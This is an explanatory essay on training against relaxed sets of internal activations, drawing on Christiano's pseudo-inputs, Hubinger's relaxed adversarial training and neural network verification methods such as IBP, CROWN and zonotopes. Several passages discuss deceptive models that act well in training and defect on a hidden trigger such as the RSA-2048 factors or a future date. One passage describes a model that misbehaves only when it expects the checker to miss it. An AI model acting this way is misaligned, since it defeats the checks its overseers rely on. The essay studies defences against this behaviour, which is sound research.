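# Convex and interval relaxations of activation space as a training adversary

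## Why an adversary would choose internal states instead of inputs

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks more reliable. A search process, called the adversary, looks for inputs on which the network fails, and training then adjusts the network so that it stops failing on them. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the network's answer. AI safety researchers adopted it because they want some assurance that a capable system will never do anything catastrophic, even in situations its developers did not foresee.

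Some failures appear only on inputs that no tester can construct. One response is to let the adversary bypass the input and set the network's internal state directly. The adversary chooses from a set of states computed with the tools of neural network verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. The set might be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, or some other convex shape. This approach is practical only if researchers can compute such sets for large models, and if the sets fit closely enough around the states a network really enters for training against them to help. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on a large language model. The evidence comes from verified small networks, verified parts of larger models, and latent adversarial training, where the adversary perturbs internal states with no proof that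 it covers the real failures.

### Training against inputs

As a formula, adversarial training is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here S is the training set of inputs x with their correct answers y, h is the network with weights θ, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The adversary picks a perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ to make the loss as large as possible. For images, Δ is usually the set of all changes that move no pixel by more than a small amount. Training adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average.

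The inner maximisation is the hard part. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case they amount to exhaustive enumeration, so most practitioners use projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in Δ, follows the gradient of the loss uphill, and projects back into Δ whenever a step leaves it. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so finding a bad δ proves that the network has a flaw, but a flaw may still exist if the search finds none. Wong's (2020) doctoral thesis contrasts adversarial training, which carries no formal guarantee, with certificates that rule out every adversarial example in a stated region.

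With images, the adversary has a small region to search, but with a general-purpose assistant it has to search all the text the model might ever receive. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), illustrated the problem in 2018 by supposing that the adversary needs 2<sup>N</sup> seconds to find the Nth failure. The thirtieth failure would then take about 34 years to find, and a deployed model will encounter far more situations than any training run can include.

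### A failure that search cannot reach

Christiano also described a model for which more searching would not help. The model behaves badly if an input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, is the product of two large primes. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still fail to produce an input that triggers the bad behavior, because it would have to factor the number first. But somebody may publish the factors one day, and a deployed model would then behave badly on any input that contained them.

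The example works because the condition is easy to check but hard to produce. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a smaller number from the same list. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that anyone could confirm the result with one division, whereas RSA-250, the previous number to be factored, had reportedly taken months of work on tens of thousands of computers. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, assuming present-day algorithms and no large quantum computer. In *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, 路老闆 (2026) could find no government, company or research team that had announced a break as of December 2026.

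Christiano calls his example silly, and it is no evidence that ordinary training produces such rules, but many conditions are easier to check than to produce. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* extends the example to deceptive models, which behave well during training in order to do something else after release. Such a model can make its behavior depend on any condition of this kind, such as the date. An adversary can type a future date into a prompt, but it cannot supply that day's real news for the model to check. The condition might even be one that nobody knows to be satisfiable, such as a text whose SHA-512 hash (a 512-bit fingerprint of the text) is all zeros. Cryptographers conjecture that such texts exist, but nobody has proved it, so an adversary could not even argue that the danger is real.

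### Asking less of the adversary

Christiano proposes relaxing the adversary's task by letting it supply a description of an input, which he calls a pseudo-input, instead of a concrete input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if the verdict is bad.

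Hubinger, following Christiano, asks only that the model's behaviour be "acceptable". Making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving the overseer is not. This modest requirement is meant to leave the model free to be good at its job.

Some descriptions have to be off limits all the same. "An input that contains X" is a fair pseudo-input. "A distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because the description has the failure built into it and no amount of training could give the model a good response. Christiano therefore sets two requirements:

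- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If a pseudo-input exists on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

A wider class of pseudo-inputs makes the adversary's search easier and the model's task harder, and a narrower class does the reverse. It is easy to make the search tractable or to keep the model's task feasible, but a scheme for relaxing the adversary's task has to do both.

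Hubinger's formal version treats a pseudo-input as a predicate, a condition that a situation either meets or does not. The penalty is the probability that a situation meeting the condition comes up after release, multiplied by the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. Weighting by probability partly serves the same purpose as the ban on unfair descriptions, because a far-fetched pseudo-input adds very little to the penalty. It also requires an overseer with well-calibrated views about situations that nobody can sample. A later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), describes a version in which the overseer is a human assisted by the model, and the model is trained to do its ordinary task and, at the same time, to lower the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

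A pseudo-input can be an internal state of the network instead of a description in English. Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector of numbers and passes a new vector to the next. The vector at a given layer, for a given input, is the network's activation, or internal state, at that layer. An activation can serve as a pseudo-input because it stands for "whatever input would produce this state", without anyone having to find that input. Instead of guessing how the model would respond, one can run the remaining layers from that state. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of reading notes that covers Christiano's work, lists among his ideas letting the adversary alter the activations "in some reasonable way" and seeing whether catastrophe follows.

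Christiano argues that gradient descent can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A model that will fail in a purposeful way under some condition must therefore, in some sense, already be testing for that condition on ordinary training data. The RSA model has to check every input for the factors, and its activations must hold the result, which so far has always been "not found". An adversary that can change this result to "found" can trigger the failure without the factors. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the network might spread the result over many neurons or encode it in a form that is hard to recognise, and then no small or obvious change would flip it.

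### Verification as a more permissive attack

Christiano's 2018 post describes a way of thinking about verification that suggests how much freedom the adversary should have over the activations. It uses duality, an idea from optimisation theory that pairs a search for the best solution (the primal problem) with a search for a proof that nothing better exists (the dual problem).

In ordinary adversarial training, the primal problem is to find one input on which the model behaves badly. The matching proof lists every possible input and shows that the model behaves well on each. For texts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, that list would have about 10<sup>470</sup> entries, far too many to check. The number of possible inputs also makes the adversary's search hard.

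A verifier can avoid checking inputs one by one by reasoning in a proof system, and Christiano observes that choosing a proof system amounts to widening the set of attacks that count. The proof shows that nothing in a larger, simpler set of "attacks" succeeds, and since that set includes every real input, the real inputs are safe too. If the set is simple enough, the proof can be short. For certain linear programming proofs, the extra attacks target an extrapolation of the model, a looser system that obeys some of the network's equations only approximately and so can enter states that the network cannot.

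This may also be useful to people who want to train a model but have no hope of a complete proof. Christiano proposes extending an external catastrophe-checker to judge the larger collection of attacks as well, then training an adversary against it. (Critics object that nobody can write down what such a checker should forbid.) The result would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense, and Christiano says only that the dual would have a subtle statistical meaning.

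### Reachable sets and relaxations

For a given region of inputs and a given layer, the reachable set is the set of all activations that inputs in the region produce at that layer. It usually has a complicated shape, so verifiers replace it with a relaxation, or over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box or a polytope, that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. A relaxation is sound if it is guaranteed to contain every reachable activation. Points in the relaxation that no input in the region produces are called unreachable states.

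A network with one input and two neurons shows all of this. The input x lies between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes z₁ = max(x, 0) and the second computes z₂ = max(−x, 0), where max(·, 0) is the ReLU, a very common nonlinearity in neural networks. Since x cannot be positive and negative at once, at least one neuron always outputs zero. The reachable set of pairs (z₁, z₂) is therefore two line segments, one from the origin to (1, 0) and the other from the origin to (0, 1).

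Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the box relaxation is the unit square. The square includes (1, 1), even though no input turns both neurons fully on. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) fits more closely, because it is the smallest convex set that contains both segments. It still includes unreachable states, such as (0.5, 0.5), but it excludes (1, 1).

Suppose the rest of the network misbehaves whenever z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1.5. The sum never actually exceeds 1, so the network is safe. An adversary that tries values of x will find no failure, but that doesn't prove the network is safe. An adversary that searches the triangle will also find none, and in this case safety is proved, because every point of the triangle satisfies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. That inequality is the dual certificate, and it covers all the infinitely many inputs at once. In the square, the best available bound comes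 from adding z₁ ≤ 1 to z₂ ≤ 1, which shows only that the sum is at most 2. This is too weak to rule out a failure, and the adversary raises a false alarm by picking (1, 1). Linear programming always has this structure. The certificate is a set of weights on the constraints, the weighted constraints add up to a bound, and the best such bound equals the worst value the adversary can reach in the relaxed set.

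Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, turned the idea into a training method for ReLU classifiers. They compute a convex outer set containing every activation that a small input perturbation can produce, and train the network to keep its worst-case loss over that set low. Because the set contains every reachable activation, the method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example among new inputs, though it may also flag some harmless inputs because the set includes activations that no allowed perturbation can produce.

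Christiano's two requirements carry over fairly directly to relaxations. Soundness helps meet the requirement about the adversary. In the RSA model, inputs that contain the factors exist, even though nobody can write one down, so a sound relaxation over all inputs of sufficient length must contain the state in which the network has found them. The adversary can select that state without factoring anything. However, soundness only ensures that the bad state is in the set. If the network's remaining layers are nonlinear, a gradient search through a convex set can still miss it. Relaxing those layers as well removes that risk but adds more unreachable states.

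What the set requires of the model depends on how many unreachable states it includes, and which ones. Some do little harm. If the trigger is the all-zero hash, the state in which the network has found one may or may not be reachable, but training the model to behave well there removes a rule that nobody wanted. Other states could do much more harm. A useful model may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do next, and a loose enough set might contain a state in which that prediction becomes the model's own plan. Training would then penalise the model for a capability it should keep, because of a state that no input can produce.

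## Choosing the internal states the adversary may use

An adversary that sets activations directly needs a rule for which activations it may choose. The rule should allow the state that a trigger (the condition that sets off the hidden bad behavior) would cause, and as few states as possible that no input can produce.

There are four main ways to draw the set. None has a standard name.

| Set | How to build it | Does it contain the state a trigger causes? | Unreachable states |
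|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated ball | Take every input within a small distance of a training input and compute a set that encloses the resulting activations | Only guaranteed if the trigger input is that close | Few for a small ball and a shallow layer, more as either grows |
| Whole-input set | Do the same for a region that holds every possible input | Always | Very many |
| Latent ball | Take every activation within a chosen radius of an observed one | Only if the radius happens to be large enough | Depends on the radius, which no calculation ties to real inputs |
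| Fitted shape | Record activations on real data and enclose them in a box or other convex shape | Only guaranteed if the state is among the recorded ones, though the shape may include it by chance | Fewer than in a whole-input set, but still many in a plain box |

### A small ball around a training input

Most verification research starts from one input and a radius. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies a verifier to language models, likewise defines a continuous set of inputs, for example all those in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than ε, and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier encloses the possible outputs of each layer in turn and tries to show that the final enclosure contains nothing unsafe. Stopping at an intermediate layer gives a set of activations that an adversary could search.

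Soundness guarantees only that this set contains every activation that inputs in the ball can produce, and the trigger input is usually far from every training input. The two factors of RSA-2048, for example, have about 309 digits each, so a prompt that contains them has some 200 tokens that an ordinary prompt lacks. A developer could compute sound sets around a million training prompts without giving the adversary the state in which the model has found the factors, unless a loose relaxation happened to include it.

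Enlarging the ball does not help much with text. A language model first converts each token to a vector, and the ball surrounds those vectors. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token's vector, the original is the only real text in the ball. If the radius is large enough to turn any token into any other, the ball contains every text of the same length, which makes it a whole-input set.

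### What a certificate for a ball guarantees

A certificate for a ball proves that the classifier's answer never changes inside it, so the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that this description is wrong for deployed systems, because a certificate does not show that the current answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, and the nearest input with a different answer may then be one that the classifier gets right. A classifier that gave every input the same class, with the same score of 0.75, would be certified everywhere but useless.

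A certificate also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a verifier certifies an image of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, out to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. By the formula that Cullen and colleagues derive, an attack that changes every value by more than 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, falls outside the certificate and may succeed.

They worry mainly that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other protections. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that certificates presented as guarantees are likely to create false confidence. That dispute is about how people use certificates after release, but hidden triggers pose a simpler problem. The RSA model behaves well on every training input and on everything nearby, so it could earn a correct certificate at each of those inputs. Even a much larger certified radius would not reach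 the trigger.

### A set that holds every input

A whole-input set solves the coverage problem by definition. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a network from Audi that computes where a car should go next from a camera image.

When each pixel could take any value, verification always produced counterexamples, but these were images that no camera on a road would record, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them.

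For a language model, one could enclose the vectors of the whole vocabulary and push that region through the layers with interval arithmetic. Many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also supply a whole-input set without any such calculation. They rescale their activations with an operation called RMS normalisation, which *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) writes in this form:

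$$u=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}}$$

Here x is an activation of d numbers, and ε is now a tiny positive constant that prevents division by zero. The squared length of the result is

$$\|u\|^2=\frac{\|x\|^2}{\varepsilon+\|x\|^2/d}=d\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{d\varepsilon+\|x\|^2}<d$$

so every normalised activation has length at most √d. A model of width d = 4096 therefore keeps all of them inside a ball of radius 64. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) leaves out ε and describes the operation as a projection onto the sphere of radius √d. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first shifts the numbers so that they sum to zero, and then projects them onto a sphere of the same radius with one dimension fewer.

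After normalising, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that one can fold the gain into the weights of the following attention layer, so the analysis can still use the sphere.

The ball contains the normalised activation for every prompt, of any length, and for any weights in the earlier layers, and it does not get looser with depth. If the RSA model ever receives the factors, its normalised activation will be in the ball. However, most current transformers normalise only a copy of the activation on its way into each block of layers, and the running total that bypasses the block is not bounded this way. Replacing the ball with a box would also make the set much looser. Each coordinate can reach 64, so the smallest box around the ball has corners at a distance of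 4,096 from the centre.

The following derivation of what the ball costs is this text's own. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" whenever w·u + b is positive, where w is a vector of weights and b is a fixed offset. Over the ball, w·u takes every value from −√d‖w‖ to √d‖w‖. The classifier can give one answer on the whole ball only if

$$|b|\ \geq\ \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|$$

which means that the offset outweighs anything the activation could contribute. Every real prompt lands in the ball, so the classifier gives every prompt the same answer and is no longer useful. Searching only the surface of the ball would not help, because the extreme values occur on the surface, at u = ±√d·w/‖w‖.

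Part of this drawback comes from the requirement itself, because a classifier that must give the same answer on every input is constant, however closely the set fits. A whole-input set is suitable only for properties that should hold on every input, such as a control signal staying between −10 and 10.

Even then, because the ball is loose, training also weakens the signal on real prompts. Let the signal be w·u with ‖w‖ = 1, and suppose that real prompts produce values between −5 and 5. The property holds comfortably for these values, but the ball also contains a state with a value of 64, which the adversary will find. To bring that value down to 10, training has to shrink w by a factor of 6.4, which leaves real signals between about −0.78 and 0.78. The earlier layers could compensate by devoting a larger share of the activation to this signal, leaving less for everything else the model has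 to represent.

Some properties can hold on every input without forcing a constant answer. Cullen and colleagues describe global robustness, which requires a model to give the same answer on any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other, unless it abstains on at least one. A useful classifier can satisfy this by abstaining near the boundaries between classes. But the condition does little about hidden triggers because it compares only nearby inputs.

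### A ball around an observed activation

For a latent ball, the developer runs the model on a real input, records the activation, and lets the adversary move it by up to a chosen radius. Latent adversarial training usually works this way. The ball contains the trigger state if the radius is at least the distance between that state and the recorded one, but nobody can measure this distance without a trigger input, so in practice the radius is a guess. Normalised activations of width 4096 all lie in the whole-input ball, which has radius 64, so any two are at most 128 apart. A radius of 128 would therefore always be enough, but it would let the adversary reach everything in the whole-input ball and more.

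A latent ball might be a good enough guess at which internal states to allow, because it permits equal movement in every direction, including those in which activations hardly vary on ordinary data. The adversary can therefore try changes that we would not expect from the training examples.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a model can receive only a countable number of prompts, and in practice a finite number. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so almost every point in any ball the adversary searches is a state that no prompt produces exactly. They also prove that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, almost surely creates an activation that no prompt produces. The proof's assumptions fit many trained transformers, but not the rounding of numbers in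 real hardware.

Mishra and colleagues experimented on three language models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. It always recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the closest available token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, so steering had moved the activations away from that prompt without bringing them near another.

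Counting unreachable states therefore does little to distinguish the four sets for language models. Even the smallest convex set around the reachable activations would consist almost entirely of unreachable points. The distance from those points to reachable ones is more informative. A network's computations are continuous, so a state extremely close to a reachable one should lead to nearly the same output probabilities. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness for later work.

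One of their results suggests that the distance between steered activations and those produced by real prompts matters. They filled a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and with 32 or more examples the model often complied with a new one, much as it did under steering. Yet its activations moved further from the steered activations as the number of examples grew. An adversary may therefore find an internal state that produces the same failure as a real prompt through a different mechanism, and fixing one need not fix the other. In another test, forcing an ordinary Llama model to begin its answer with "Here" made it comply 93% of the time. This never worked on a version that had undergone latent adversarial training, but steering that version still succeeded 91% of the time.

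### A shape fitted to recorded activations

The fourth method builds the set from training data. Cheng and colleagues used it because sets computed from all possible images were too loose. They recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values over the training images, so a neuron whose values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 got the interval [−0.1, 0.6]. The resulting boxes were often still too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, which excluded some combinations of values that never occur.

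A fitted shape is guaranteed to contain the activations used to build it, but it may not contain new ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore make their proofs conditional on activations staying inside the shape. A monitor checks every activation while the car is driving and raises a warning if one falls outside. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the same arrangement with a small buffer added to each interval.

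This method has a particular weakness with hidden triggers. Christiano argues that the RSA model must check every input for the factors. If he is right and a single neuron holds the result, that neuron's recorded value never changes, so the fitted box has almost no width in that direction. The adversary then has the least freedom where the trigger would act. A monitor could compensate by raising a warning when the trigger state falls outside the box. But if the network spreads the result over many neurons, each might stay within its usual range, and the trigger state could then be inside the box.

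The monitor is useful only if it doesn't flag ordinary inputs, and this is difficult to achieve in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often a new data point lies in the convex hull of earlier ones, the smallest convex set that contains them. For points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d earlier points. For d = 4096, this is about 10<sup>613</sup> points.

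Real activations are not uniform, but the same problem appears. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number internal representation that a trained image network computes for each ImageNet picture and kept a random subset of the numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, so more new activations would fall inside the hull if the data were confined to a few dimensions. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images lie outside the hull of the training images but much closer to it than random points do, which is a reason to add a buffer around the hull.

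A box is larger than the convex hull of the same activations, but it still excludes some new ones. If N activations set the limits, a new activation falls outside them in any given coordinate with probability of about 2/(N + 1). With 9,900 recorded activations and 4,096 coordinates, a new activation falls outside the limits in 0.83 coordinates on average, and it stays inside the whole box only about 44% of the time if the coordinates are independent. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotated box to 9,900 activations from harmful prompts in a Llama model of this width, and the box contained only 23% of activations from new harmful prompts.

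Random sampling from a larger input region can still miss internal states that rare inputs produce. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates neuron ranges from such samples, and its guarantee holds, with a stated probability, for a stated fraction of the region. Texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048 are such a small fraction of all texts that the guarantee may cover none of them.

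### Deciding what counts as unacceptable

The adversary also needs a criterion for which states in its search set count as failures. For a small ball around a labelled image, the image's label applies to the whole ball. Points in a whole-input set or a fitted shape have no label or text attached. Points in a latent ball can be judged against the original prompt, but a perturbation large enough to reach a trigger may also change the model's internal representation of what the user asked.

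Kezins and colleagues met this problem when they verified guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. Harm has no natural definition as a region of possible texts, so they defined it as a region of activations around known harmful prompts. This made the calculation easy, but they could not turn a point where the classifier failed back into a prompt for a person to read and judge. The region also covers only the kinds of harm in the data used to build it, so a certificate based on prompts about toxic speech does not extend to prompts about weapons or self-harm.

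One remedy is to define unacceptable behavior on the model's outputs, by running the remaining layers from the chosen state and inspecting the result. This works for outputs that would be wrong in any situation, but most harmful outputs are harmful only in some contexts. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, and an activation chosen by the adversary may not correspond to any request to judge the deletion against.

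A learned classifier can supply some of the missing context. Cheng and colleagues trained a small one that takes the same activation as the final layers of the driving network and predicts whether the road bends to the right. They then searched for an activation that the classifier labels as a right bend but that makes the network steer far to the left. They proved that no such activation exists as long as the monitor raises no warning. They could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead on such a road, and they suspect that the problem lies in the network itself.

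The checker can also be wrong. If it misses a bend with probability γ, the proof does not cover the missed cases, and Cheng and colleagues weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ. For other properties, such as traffic in the neighbouring lane, their checkers did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information irrelevant to steering. An adversary makes the problem worse because it searches for states on which the checker is wrong, many of which will be unreachable and unlike anything in the checker's training data.

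*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* assumes that acceptable and unacceptable actions are distinct enough for a model to learn the difference. It adds that this would not be enough if the model under training had learned to predict the checker's verdicts and misbehaved only when it expected the checker not to catch it.

Christiano accepts that specification looks at first like a fatal problem for verification, and he suggests three ways around it, none of which he considers satisfactory by itself. A developer could train a reliable model of a human overseer and verify the fast model against it. The overseer model could be slow because it would not need to run after release. The developer could also build trust in stages, using a trusted model of a weaker overseer to obtain a trusted model of a stronger one. The third suggestion is the extended catastrophe-checker, which would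 judge relaxed attacks as well as real ones.

The extended checker works fairly well with relaxed sets. If the checker is a neural network, one can attach it to the end of the model and compute bounds through both. The resulting upper bound on the checker's danger score holds for every state in the set. If the checker takes the request as input as well as the response, the set must also include a relaxed version of the request, and the checker must give sensible scores to pairs that no conversation could produce.

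A commenter on Christiano's post objected that nobody can write down a good specification. The commenter also argued that most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, whereas querying one based on human judgment takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that a checker somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. The commenter answered that the main problem was the number of queries, because a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, and the ratio would grow in more complex environments.

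Christiano doubted that this is true in general. Some properties are easy to satisfy, meaning that a random model has them or that every model has a close neighbour that does. If the property is easy and the task is hard enough to need almost all of the model's capacity, verification may add little to the computation needed for training. The commenter agreed that the number of queries was therefore not a clear obstacle.

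Bound propagation further weakens the objection about compute, because it evaluates the checker once for a whole set of states instead of once per state. But it needs the checker's weights, so a human overseer cannot directly serve as the checker, and a learned substitute may be wrong about what is harmful.

Christiano's reply also depends on which states the property has to cover. The model already kept the control signal between −10 and 10 on real prompts, so the property was easy to satisfy there. Enforcing it over the ball of radius 64 reduced the signal's strength by more than four-fifths.

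## Computing bounds on internal states layer by layer

The propagated ball and the whole-input set take more work to compute than a latent ball, which needs only a radius, or a fitted shape, which needs only recorded data. Researchers have to carry a region of inputs through the network one layer at a time, mostly using intervals, linear relaxations or zonotopes. If a set is sound, meaning it contains every reachable activation at its layer, and the rule for the next layer encloses every output that layer can produce from it, then the next set is also sound. The same rules can carry a ball around an activation at layer 10 forward to layer 20.

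One small network is enough to compare the methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad z_i=\max(h_i,0),\qquad y=z_1+z_2$$

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses these two neurons for a similar comparison. The hidden state is the pair (z₁, z₂), and y is a danger score that must stay below some limit. If both neurons are on, y = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y equals that neuron's output, h₁ or h₂, which is also at most 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the reachable hidden states fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

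### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a centre μ and a radius r for every neuron. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The minus signs go because, in the worst case for a given neuron, every input moves in whichever direction raises that neuron's value. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can act on the two ends of the interval separately, and [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

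In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. h₁ and h₂ then have centre 0 and radius 2, z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. An adversary searching this box picks the hidden state (2, 2). No allowed input produces that state, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The box includes it because each neuron's range is computed separately, ignoring the inputs they share.

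Choosing better boxes does not fix this. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network in which even the smallest box after the first ReLU layer contains unreachable points, and later layers add to the error. The quantity that must stay below zero never exceeds −0.3, but IBP can only show that it is at most 0.6.

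### Linear relaxation

A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region, so that l < 0 < u. A stable ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and a verifier can treat it exactly. For an unstable one, the verifier replaces the bent line of the ReLU with a triangle:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge h,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}$$

The last inequality bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the inequalities define the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u.

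In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so each neuron satisfies z ≤ h/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2. If the verifier inserts the separate limits h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 2, it gets 4, the same bound as with intervals. If it inserts the definitions of h₁ and h₂ instead, x₂ cancels, leaving y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

This substitution, repeated through every layer, is called back-substitution. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of neurons, the verifier goes through these steps:

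1. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by a lower line z ≥ αh, where the slope α is anything from 0 to 1.
2. Write each h in terms of the previous layer's neurons, which gives a new weighted sum one layer earlier.
3. Repeat until only inputs remain. Over an input box with centre μ and radius r, the sum a·x + d is at most a·μ + |a|·r + d.

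The lines for each neuron depend on its bounds l and u, so the verifier must bound every neuron in the earlier layers before it can bound the later ones. CROWN and DeepPoly are two versions of this procedure. α-CROWN, a later version, also adjusts the slopes α by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

The relaxed maximum of 3 occurs, for instance, at the input (1, 0), where h₁ and h₂ both equal 1. The real network produces the state (1, 1) there, but the triangles let each neuron rise to 1.5, so the adversary can pick (1.5, 1.5). The real network cannot reach that state because it would need x₁ = 1.5. Other states, such as (2, 1), also give 3 and are unreachable for the same reason.

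If the safety limit on y is 3.5, the triangle relaxation certifies the network, while the intervals raise a false alarm at (2, 2). If the limit is 2.5, both raise a false alarm, even though y never exceeds 2.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, g_q, and contains every point of the form

$$c+\sum_{i=1}^{q} g_i\,\beta_i,\qquad -1\le\beta_i\le 1$$

The coefficients β are called noise terms. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, picture a zonotope as the shadow that a q-dimensional cube casts in fewer dimensions. Neurons can share noise terms, which represent their dependence on the same inputs. A linear layer loses no precision, because multiplying the centre and the directions by W and adding b to the centre gives the exact image of the set.

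An unstable ReLU does cost precision. Its graph lies in a band of slope s = u/(u − l) and height e = −ul/(u − l), so the verifier writes

$$z = s\,h+\frac{e}{2}+\frac{e}{2}\,\beta_{\text{new}}$$

and each unstable ReLU adds one noise term that no other neuron has yet. For the two neurons of the example, s = 1/2 and e = 1. With x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂, the hidden state is

$$z_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\beta_1+\beta_2)+\tfrac12\beta_3,\qquad z_2=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\beta_1-\beta_2)+\tfrac12\beta_4$$

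The sum is y = 1 + β₁ + β₃/2 + β₄/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches the triangle's, and (1.5, 1.5) is again among the worst states. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound, which was correctly 0, because the band has parallel sides and so includes negative activations, which a ReLU cannot output.

Zonotopes are convenient for an adversary that searches by gradient because it can adjust the noise terms and clip each one back to [−1, 1], which is as easy as clipping to a box. Projecting onto the set that the triangles define requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The noise terms also link the chosen state to a candidate input. For example, the state (1.5, 1.5) has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so the adversary can run the real network on (1, 0), which gives y = 2. Koller and colleagues search for real failures this way.

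### Time and memory

| Method | Work | Numbers stored for a layer of n neurons | Upper bound on y | Limit of 3.5 | Limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | One forward pass for the centres and one for the radii | 2n | 4 | Certified: no | Certified: no |
| Zonotope | One forward pass that carries q noise terms | n(q + 1) | 3 | Certified: yes | Certified: no |
| Triangles with back-substitution | A backward pass from every layer, with a row of weights for each neuron | About 2n² while bounding the layer | 3 | Certified: yes | Certified: no |

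In a plain network of L layers with n neurons each, IBP needs about 2Ln² multiplications. Back-substitution needs about L(L − 1)n³, because for every layer it pushes an n-by-n matrix through all earlier layers, once for the upper bounds and once for the lower ones. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 4,500 times as many multiplications as IBP. On the same network, with 1,000 inputs and half of the ReLUs unstable, a zonotope ends up with 6,000 noise terms and six million stored numbers, compared with 2,000 for the box.

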